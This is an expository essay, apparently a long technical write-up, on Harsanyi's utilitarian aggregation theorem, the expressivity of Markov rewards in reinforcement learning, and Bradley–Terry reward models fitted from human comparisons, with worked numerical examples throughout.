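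Suppose we could measure well-being on a scale from 0 to 100, and that everyone's VNM utility is its square root. Such people are cautious. They are indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and a coin flip between 100 and 0, since both have an expected utility of 5. Now compare two outcomes for a pair of them:

| Well-being | Total well-being | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
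| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |

A group that maximizes the equally weighted sum of utilities chooses the first outcome, while a utilitarian, who maximizes total well-being, chooses the second.

Weymark (1991) sharpened the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The VNM axioms concern only how people rank lotteries, and expected utility is one way to represent that ranking with numbers. If we square everyone's expected utility, the new numbers rank every lottery in the same order. The group's ranking also stays the same, but it is now given by the sum of the square roots of the new numbers. So whether the formula is a plain sum depends on which numbers we use to represent people's preferences.

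Greaves replies that the objection assumes there is a definite quantity of well-being that the sum fails to measure. We might agree about which lives are better for a person even if there is no fact about how much better they are. She compares this with asking whether a cubic package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Physicists faced a similar choice about "mass" after Einstein, and they could reasonably pick one precise meaning. On this view, Harsanyi did the same for well-being by adopting the VNM scale.

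Greaves knows of only three attempts to fix a scale of well-being that neither use lotteries nor simply transform VNM utility. The first counts the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness. The second would use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. The third adds up separate contributions from things like health and housing, which works only if they don't interact. Greaves sees no reason to expect physical measures like the first two to track how much a change matters to someone, whereas the VNM scale comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking. Her conclusion about what "well-being" means is tentative.

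The reply is less helpful to a designer who has already chosen another measure. If a hospital tells its scheduling system to count years of healthy life, that total is a definite quantity, and the sum of VNM utilities may fail to measure it. Greaves accepts that Sen's objection would succeed if "well-being" already referred to a scale of this kind.

### A partial defense of Harsanyi

Fleurbaey and Mongin respond to Sen's objection by starting with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured independently of lotteries. They assume this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Given some technical conditions, including enough diversity in what people want, they prove that each person's well-being must then be a VNM utility for that person. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that any group satisfying his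 conditions maximizes a weighted sum of well-being.

The square-root example violates their assumption. A utilitarian is indifferent between (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50), because all three total 100. If the extended ranking met Harsanyi's conditions, it would maximize a weighted sum of the square roots. The weights would have to be equal, because the utilitarian is indifferent between the first two outcomes. But with equal weights, (50, 50) scores about 1.41 times as much as either of the others.

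Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that a utilitarian could reject the assumption only by rejecting the VNM axioms or the Pareto condition. The example shows why someone might do so. Both people prefer a well-being of 30 for certain, with a utility of about 5.5, to a coin flip between 100 and 0, with an expected utility of 5. But the coin flip has an expected well-being of 50, so a system that maximized expected total well-being would impose it on them against their preferences. When people are cautious in this way, a designer must choose between maximizing expected well-being and respecting unanimous preferences.

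The defense is also partial because the weights may be unequal. Greaves rejects the defense's starting point because adding a second symbol for "true" well-being doesn't give that symbol a definite meaning. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers two other defenses. He finds that one gives no compelling moral reason to use the VNM scale, and that the other relies on information about strength of preference that the VNM axioms don't supply.

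### A coin flip for an indivisible good

The LessWrong post defends the VNM axioms by citing wide agreement that any rational agent must satisfy them. Apart from the doubts discussed earlier, a group may have its own reason to violate the independence axiom, as in the example of the last piece of candy. The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard version in 1967, in which an indivisible good must go to one of two people with equal claims to it, and a coin flip would give both a fair chance.

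Suppose the good would raise either Alice's or Bob's utility from 1 to 2. With equal weights, giving it to either of them scores 3, and so does a coin flip, since each then expects 1.5. The group can flip a coin to break the tie, but it can't strictly prefer doing so. If the good would raise Alice's utility to 2.01 instead, she always gets it. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of a fair chance conflict with the independence axiom.

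*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) replaces independence with two conditions that apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries. First, the group must also be indifferent between, for example, a mixture of them in the proportions 1/3 to 2/3 and one in the proportions 2/3 to 1/3. Second, if people disagree about which lottery is better, the group must strictly prefer a fair coin flip between the two to either one. Together with strong Pareto and a continuity condition, these conditions yield another representation theorem, in which the group maximizes a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities that favors balance between them.

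The product of two people's expected utilities is an example. Giving the good to Alice scores 2 × 1 = 2, while the coin flip scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The coin flip still scores higher if the good is worth slightly more to Alice.

Harsanyi replied that anyone acting for society should follow "higher standards of rationality" than in private life. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) reports that Sen doubted that higher standards require the independence axiom. The paper adds that Harsanyi's conditions prevent a society from being more cautious about risk than its members, which does not seem like a higher standard.

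Another objection is that the group would never stop flipping. If Alice wins, the good still has to go to one of two people, so the reason for flipping seems to apply again. Epstein and Segal answer that Alice and Bob no longer have equal claims, because both have had their chance. In the example, a plan to flip again whenever Alice wins would leave her with a 25% chance overall. The product would be 1.25 × 1.75, or about 2.19, which is lower than if the group accepted the first result. A machine that follows this rule therefore has to remember the first flip.

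Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that already distributes talents at birth. Epstein and Segal agree that nature's lottery can be as good as an artificial one. Their conditions call for a coin flip only when the group is indifferent between the options, and the group may not be indifferent if chance has already favored one person.

Counting the coin flip as part of the outcome, as a commenter suggested for the candy, doesn't reconcile a preference for flipping with the independence axiom if Alice and Bob care only about who gets the good. Both are then indifferent between Alice winning the good in a coin flip and Alice getting it without one, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. The new description helps only if someone in the group values the fair procedure itself. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional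 Welfare Analysis* (2024) instead uses a planner who weighs people's utilities but chooses at random, which gives both people a chance.

### When unanimity nearly holds

A system trained on people's preferences will probably violate unanimity sometimes. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) proves that if the violations are small, the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone ranks x at least as high as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum, with no negative weights and a constant added, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. The converse also holds.

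For example, in a version of the fence example, the group assigns utility 0 to cleaning Alice's room, 0.9 to a red fence and 1 to a blue one. Alice and Bob are indifferent about the color, so the group violates unanimity by up to 0.1. If we give Bob a weight of 0.95 and Alice a weight of 0, the weighted sum is 0 for the room and 0.95 for either fence, which is always within 0.05 of the group's utility. But if the group instead assigns 0 to the red fence, the violation is as large as the whole range of the group's utilities, and no weighted sum approximates them better than a constant does.

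With finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation. A designer could therefore measure how far a system is from maximizing any weighted sum by searching for the worst case in which it overrules its users' unanimous ranking. The result still assumes that the users and the system satisfy the VNM axioms exactly, so it doesn't cover a system that prefers Diamond's coin flip.

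### Building a system for several users

A designer who wants a shared system to satisfy the VNM axioms and respect unanimity has to build one that behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't show that other designs are worse. The product rule, for example, violates the independence axiom, but it never overrules a unanimous preference, and it doesn't reverse its own plans if it remembers past coin flips. So the theorem constrains the design only if the designer has some other reason to want the system to satisfy independence.

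The guarantee of fixed weights is also narrow. Weymark describes the theorem as a "single-profile" result, meaning that it covers one fixed set of individual preferences. If Alice's tastes change, her weight may change too. The theorem also assumes a fixed group, so it provides no rule for comparing outcomes with different numbers of users. Finally, it requires everyone to accept the same probabilities, which Alice and Bob did not in Critch's cake example. For such cases, Peitler and Schlag cite Mongin's impossibility result, which shows that a group generally cannot both respect unanimity and maximize expected utility with probabilities of its own.

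The designer must still find people's utilities, and the ones that are easy to collect may not be the ones in Harsanyi's theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify training language models on the average of users' utilities. Like the utilities fitted to language models, these are scaled by how consistently users choose, not by their choices between gambles. A user who picks one output over another 73% of the time has a utility gap of 1, and a user who does so 88% of the time has a gap of 2. Averaging these numbers treats the second user's preference as twice as strong, though that user may only be more certain about a difference that hardly matters. The theorem supports the average only if this scale matches the one that choices between gambles would give, and the designer must still decide how much each user counts.

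## Which goals a reward function can express

Harsanyi's theorem combines several people's utilities into one number, whereas reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, starts with one. At each step, the system observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It learns a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 81% as much.

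The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. If he is right, a designer can state any goal as a reward and leave the rest to standard learning algorithms.

Whether the hypothesis has any content depends on what information the reward can use. A reward that depends on the whole history can make any deterministic policy optimal, as Shah's construction showed. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that it can also express any preferences over lotteries of histories that satisfy the VNM axioms. The reward for each step is the utility of the history after the step minus its utility before. If the utility goes from 0 to 2 to 5, the rewards are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. In this form the hypothesis adds nothing to von Neumann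 and Morgenstern's theorem, and computing the reward may require a complete record of the past. Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A reward restricted in this way cannot express some goals.

### Rice and potatoes

Suppose a robot cooks lunch and dinner and serves either rice or potatoes with each. Its owner wants rice at one meal and potatoes at the other, in either order. So both orders should be optimal, and serving the same thing twice should be worse. The state is just "lunch" or "dinner", and dinner follows lunch whatever the robot serves.

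No Markov reward expresses the owner's goal of having rice at one meal and potatoes at the other, in either order. If both orders are optimal, rice and potatoes must be equally good choices at lunch and equally good choices at dinner, so all four combinations are optimal. Accepting nearly optimal policies doesn't help either, because the two policies the owner wants can't both score higher than the two the owner doesn't want. Each of the four possible rewards (rice at lunch, potatoes at lunch, and so on) occurs once in each pair of policies, so the two pairs have the same combined total.

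The problem disappears if the reward at dinner can depend on what the robot served for lunch. The reward can then be 1 if the two meals differ and 0 otherwise. In practice, the designer would add the lunch choice to the state, which makes the reward Markov again and lets standard algorithms work.

This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that a policy might produce. For each, they prove that no Markov reward works for some tasks in some environments. In another example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

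Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if only one policy is acceptable, and it is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But choosing that reward requires knowing the policy in advance, so they study a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the designer also needs the reward to distinguish better from worse among the policies that training does find.

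### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm for designing rewards. The designer describes the environment and lists the acceptable policies. The algorithm adds the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single choice, then computes how often each policy takes each action in each state. Since a policy's total reward depends only on these frequencies, linear equations and inequalities can express the requirement that all acceptable policies earn the same total reward and exceed the others by some margin. Linear programming finds the rewards with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that none exist.

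In the meals example, "rice then potatoes" must earn more reward than rice twice, so potatoes at dinner must earn more than rice by at least the margin. "Potatoes then rice" must also earn more than potatoes twice, so rice at dinner must earn more than potatoes by at least the same margin. Both conditions can hold only if the margin is zero or negative, so the algorithm reports failure.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and there are similar algorithms for the two kinds of ranking. Abel and colleagues tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

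If the algorithm finds no suitable reward, the designer learns, before spending time adjusting rewards, that the state or the learning objective has to change. The designer must also know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The algorithm can search for a shared reward if the designer supplies a finite list of environments.

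### An axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start with preferences over lotteries of histories and add a fifth axiom to the four VNM axioms. Let t be a single step, meaning an observation and an action, and let tA be that step followed by a lottery A over what comes next. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, says that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

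1/(1 + γ(t)) · tA + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · tB + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

If γ(t) = 1, both sides are coin flips. On the left, the agent gets either A after an extra step t or B immediately. On the right, it gets either B after the extra step or A immediately. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to whether the step delays A or B. A smaller γ(t) changes the odds to compensate for the agent's impatience.

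In terms of utilities, the axiom says that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

So a past step can weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. The meal example violates this, because potatoes are the better dinner after rice at lunch, and rice is the better dinner after potatoes at lunch.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes u(tA) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). We can call u(t) the reward for the step. Applying the equation repeatedly breaks the utility of any history into a sum of discounted rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with discount factors that may vary from step to step, represents them in this way. They also provide a computer-checked proof in Lean 4.

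The result is extended to policies by assuming that one policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good at every length beyond some point. This assumption excludes preferences between policies that differ only in situations that never arise.

The fifth axiom makes a utility function over histories far more compact. If preferences in the earlier system with ten actions and 10²⁰ action sequences satisfy it and depend only on the actions, ten rewards and ten discount factors are enough to represent them. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for finding these numbers from the preferences. For example, if a step is worth 2 when it happens once and 3.8 when it happens twice in a row, the repetition adds 1.8, so the step's discount factor is 1.8/2 = 0.9.

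### Adding memory to the state

When preferences satisfy the four VNM axioms but not the fifth axiom, the designer should change the state and work out how much of the past it has to record.

Often a few facts about the past are enough to determine the reward. *Reward machines*, which *Reward Machines* (2020) describes in detail, track these facts with a small program that is always in one of finitely many modes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to find equipment, mine either gold or platinum, and then go to a market. It earns 1 at the market if it mined gold and 1.1 if it mined platinum. The reward for reaching the market depends on the past only through the machine's current mode, so adding the mode to the state makes the reward Markov. The 2025 paper extends the method to rewards that vary at random, which ordinary reward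 machines can't represent.

A machine with finitely many modes can't keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a place, but other kinds of memory can. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a condition under which an enlarged state can represent preferences that depend on the history, and notes that one small addition to the state is often enough. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for rewards computed by a similar monitor, the best policy needs to consider only the current state and the monitor's mode.

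Expressing an attitude to risk often requires a record of the total reward so far. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble with a 50% chance of 11 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a designer may want the system to be cautious. Economists often model a cautious agent as maximizing the expected value of a function of the reward, such as its square root, which gives √5 ≈ 2.24 for the certain reward and 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66 for the gamble.

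Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov rewards can have a total that always equals the square root of the old total, for any nontrivial reward when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If new rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order as the old ones, their total can differ only in its scale and zero point. This is because the best choice can depend on past rewards. A system that maximizes the expected square root of its total should prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing if it has collected nothing so far. If it has already collected 100, it should take the gamble, because 0.5 × √111 + 0.5 × √100 ≈ 10.27, while √105 ≈ 10.25.

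If there is no discounting and the state includes the total so far, the designer can set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of the total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies algorithms that add a similar running total to the state and can optimize for goals such as keeping the final total within a certain range.

### Objectives with different discount rates

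Even if each of a system's objectives has a Markov reward, their combination may not. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted totals gives

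| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent evaluates its options the same way tomorrow, it will again prefer to play first. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this conflict is unavoidable in general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and are indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, they maximize a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose also that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Today, tomorrow's work is discounted by a factor of 0.9 and tomorrow's play by 0.5, so if the weights are equal today, they must be 0.9 and 0.5 tomorrow. A Markov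 combination would keep them equal. No Markov combination satisfies all these conditions for every set of objectives, although a fixed weighted sum works if the discount factors are the same.

The solution is to add a weight for each objective to the state and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at each step. With weights of 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play on the second day, working every day is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan. Critch's robot updated its weights in much the same way, but it multiplied each party's weight by the probabilities that party had given to events.

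One drawback is that the first day's preferences then govern the system forever. By the eleventh day, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.001 and the weight on work to about 0.35. Pitis suggests pulling the weights slightly back toward the user's current preferences at each step. In one example, the user gradually comes to value a day of play every ten days. With a pull of 2% per step, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for never playing again. The theorem doesn't determine how much consistency to give up, so the designer has to decide whose preferences should count.

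### When more memory doesn't help

If a goal violates one of the VNM axioms, no expected sum of rewards represents it, even if the rewards can depend on the entire past. The designer then has to change the learning objective.

Skalse and Abate consider systems with several reward functions, for example one for speed and one for safety. They prove that if a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining the expected total of each reward, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. This resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but it needs only the lotteries that policies can produce in one environment, not all possible lotteries. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't express the goal of maximizing the lowest total, maximizing the number of totals that reach a target, or maximizing one total subject to a minimum for another. The theorem still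 applies if a designer adds memory to the state, since the enlarged problem also has Markov rewards.

Limits on an average violate the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. In a similar example, a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while causing at most $1 of damage a day on average.

| | Deliveries | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 5 | $1 |
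| Fast route | 10 | $2 |
| Staying home | 0 | $0 |

The slow route is better than the fast one, which breaks the limit. But if each is mixed with a 50% chance of staying home, the fast route averages 5 deliveries and $1 of damage, which is within the limit, while the slow route averages only 2.5 deliveries. The preference reverses, even though both routes were mixed with the same alternative.

A penalty on the variance of the total also breaks independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, but a coin flip between them scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, less than either. Maximizing the expected square root of the total is also cautious, but it satisfies the VNM axioms and needs only memory. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding memory for a task with a variance penalty, too. That can make the best policy in their example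 optimal, but it can't in general reproduce the penalty's ranking of the other policies.

Researchers have developed special algorithms for several of these goals. Skalse and Abate also sketch a general method. The system estimates each total separately, then adjusts its policy to increase any smooth function of the totals that the designer chooses. Using several rewards can also replace memory. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, any set of deterministic policies can be characterized by a list of Markov rewards. In the meals example, one reward could count servings of rice and another servings of potatoes, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned at least 1 of each.

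*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar distinction for animals. Having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because the state can include how much each drive matters at the moment. The paper argues that the form of a drive can be a problem for the hypothesis, for instance when the drive sets a minimum to reach rather than a quantity to maximize.

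Dropping the continuity axiom has milder consequences. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a designer for whom any increase in the chance of a disaster is worse than any loss of ordinary reward. They prove that such preferences require two numbers. The system first maximizes the probability of avoiding disaster and uses expected reward only to break ties. Under conditions like those for ordinary rewards, there is still a best policy that depends only on the current state and never randomizes. If the designer instead limits average damage, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the system starts.

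Like any absolute prohibition, putting safety first in this way has the drawback of ruling out every trade-off. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities are appropriate only when no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon in practice. They add that one ordinary reward may be enough for a specific task in a known environment.

The completeness axiom excludes preferential gaps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that involve incomparable options. Thornley's shutdown proposal gives agents such a goal, and the researchers who tested it had to change the training method.

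### Goals about what could happen

Suppose a cleaning robot must always be *able* to return to its charger, whether or not it does return. One house has a ramp up from its sunken living room. Another has only a step, which the robot can drive down but not climb. Entering the living room should reduce the robot's reward in the second house but not in the first, even though the robot takes the same action in the same state.

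Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. They prove that, in any one environment, some Markov reward ranks policies exactly as a modal goal does. But if the goal really depends on what is possible, no single Markov reward does so in every environment. A designer who knows the house can work out which places have a way back and write the reward by hand, but reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know in detail.

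Here the designer should give the reward function a model of the environment as an input, so that a program can check whether there is a way back to the charger. The system must then learn or receive such a model, and errors in the model become errors in the reward. Modal goals may be worth this effort because they can make a system more robust. A robot trained in an imperfect simulation is probably safer if it learned to avoid both danger and the places from which it could quickly get into danger.

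### Choosing how to write a goal down

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards with sentences. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. The rewards and the rule for adding them up are the syntax, and the resulting preferences over policies are the meaning. Different rewards can therefore mean the same thing, as different sentences can.

One of their examples is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets the intermediate goal of running faster than the day before. If the runner earns 1 point for each minute of improvement, alternating between 250 and 240 minutes earns 10 points every second day without any lasting progress. If the runner also loses a point for each minute of decline, the gains and losses cancel out. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues identifies the form such extra rewards must take so that they never change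 which policies are best.

Abel and Ho compare eleven ways to write down goals, including Markov rewards, strict priorities, temporal logic and programs that produce rewards, by what each can express and how easily algorithms can work with it. Their article mostly organizes existing results, but they overstate one. They informally restate Abel and colleagues' theorem as the claim that every finite environment has a task no Markov reward can express. This is false for an environment with one state and two actions, where a reward can favor either action or make them equal.

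*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective more systematically. It counts one method as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. Many methods can't be ranked against each other. For example, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can, in general, optimize objectives written in the most expressive methods. They advise designers to choose a method for each task, and they point out that many techniques for learning rewards from people assume a Markov reward.

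## Reward models learned from comparisons

Many goals are hard to state formally. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of a forum post, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. Developers of language models collect such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For now, we assume that one person makes all the comparisons, since pooling several people's choices raises separate problems.

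### Fitting scores to choices

The usual method relies on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output y a score r(y) and assumes that the person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Put differently, the gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks A.

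Fitting means finding the scores that make the person's choices most probable. If someone compares A with B ten times and picks A seven times, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the scorer is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, training reduces −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The trained network can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

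This is still the normal approach. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the Bradley–Terry model the standard in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents the same formula for fitting it.

### What the formula excludes

The Bradley–Terry model represents a person's choices with scores, which rules out some patterns of choice. Since gaps in scores add up, odds must multiply. If the odds of choosing A over B are 7 to 3, and those of B over C are also 7 to 3, then the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. Someone who picks A over C only 70% of the time doesn't fit the model, even though these preferences aren't circular. Conversely, if the odds multiply in this way for every three outputs, and no probability is exactly 0 or 1, suitable scores exist. With ten outputs, nine gaps have to account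 for all 45 pairs, so the model can easily be wrong.

It fails most clearly on cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the person compares each pair equally often. The three gaps d₁, d₂ and d₃ lead from A back to A, so they add up to zero. A pair with gap d contributes, on average,

0.7 × log σ(d) + 0.3 × log σ(−d) = log σ(−d) + 0.7d

to the logarithm of the probability that the fit maximizes. Over the three pairs, the 0.7d terms cancel. What remains is largest when every gap is zero, because log σ curves downward. So the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 50% throughout. The figure of 70% has dropped out of the calculation, which means that a person who followed the cycle 99% of the time would get the same scores.

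*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) tested this on language model outputs. It used four sets of cyclic comparisons, built, for example, by favoring the more honest answer in one kind of pair, the more truthful one in another and the more helpful one in a third. Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices correctly. No ranking could do much better, since any ranking of three things gets at least one pair in the cycle wrong. Because the cycles were artificial, the test shows what such models can represent but doesn't measure how often real choices are cyclic.

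### Models without a single score

A network that reads both outputs together and predicts the choice can represent cyclic preferences. But comparing every pair among 100 outputs takes 4,950 predictions instead of 100 scores, and the prediction can depend on which output comes first.

Zhang and colleagues instead give each output a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, so each output is a point on a plane. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B is at (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of A over B are

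a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

For points at distance 1 from the center, this is the sine of the angle from A to B. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, each is 120° from the next. The sine of 120° is 0.87, and σ(0.87) is 70%, so three points on a circle reproduce the cycle that the Bradley–Terry model could not fit. On the four artificial datasets, this kind of model predicted every choice correctly.

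With long enough lists, it can reproduce any table of log-odds, so it excludes nothing and, like Shah's utility function, is only another way of writing the table down. It makes predictions about new pairs only if the designer keeps the lists short or the network has to compute the lists from the text.

Short lists bring back restrictions, and not always sensible ones. On the circle, an output beats only the outputs within half a turn ahead of it. A cycle goes all the way around, so no point can beat every member of one. Yet a person might well have circular preferences among three mediocre answers and prefer a fourth to all of them. Huang and colleagues prove that longer lists allow some cases of this kind, but that for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a clear winner. Their solution is to add the Bradley–Terry score back in:

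log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + a cyclic term

A good fourth answer can then simply have a high score.

The practical gains are modest so far. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, Zhang and colleagues' model was right 82.3% of the time and Bradley–Terry 74.9% when both used a small language model. With a larger one, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each item in that test has one designated right answer, so the improvement may come from the extra numbers and have little to do with cycles. Huang and colleagues report consistent improvements over both earlier models on the newer RewardBench 2, and highlight one of 1.23%.

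### Training toward an equilibrium

If a model doesn't give each output a single score, the developer may have nothing to maximize. When preferences form a cycle, every output in it loses to another. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives this as the reason for aiming at a Nash equilibrium instead, an approach that *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced for language models.

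The idea is to treat training as a game between two policies. Each proposes an output, and the one that the person prefers wins. The developer looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists if policies can randomize. In the example, the policy picks A, B and C with equal probability. Against an opponent that always produces A, it wins

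1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5

of the time, and the same holds against B or C. A policy that always produced A would lose 70% of the time to C. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, there is exactly one equilibrium if the game also penalizes both players for straying from a reference policy.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the game without the penalty has the familiar solution of producing the output with the highest score. So the choice between the two methods matters only when no set of scores fits the comparisons, but then it matters a lot, because only one of them is designed to randomize.

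Evidence that this produces better language models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained models for three rounds in four set-ups and had GPT-4-turbo judge the answers. In all four, models trained with the general preference model won more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores. But the first group also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they won less often in all four. Huang and colleagues' combined method reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75%, higher than earlier methods that used either kind of preference model, but it changed both the training procedure and the preference model.

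### Separating goals from errors

Even scores that predict a person's choices perfectly may not measure what the person wants. This problem predates language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward from behavior and described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A constant reward is always one of them, just as a constant utility function fits any behavior. Early methods therefore added a criterion, such as choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

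These methods assume that people act optimally or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. Any reward fits any behavior if we choose the planner to match. For instance, the planner may always produce the behavior we saw, whatever the reward is.

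One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program can be used to generate the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. But three useless explanations are hardly longer than that:

- The person has no goals and just behaves this way.
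- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. (This is Shah's construction again.)
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time.

They argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must record the size of each bias. For example, in one experiment, reminding people of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If "wants to win at chess but makes mistakes" explains someone's games, then "wants to lose at chess and is bad at losing" explains them just as well and takes about one more line of code.

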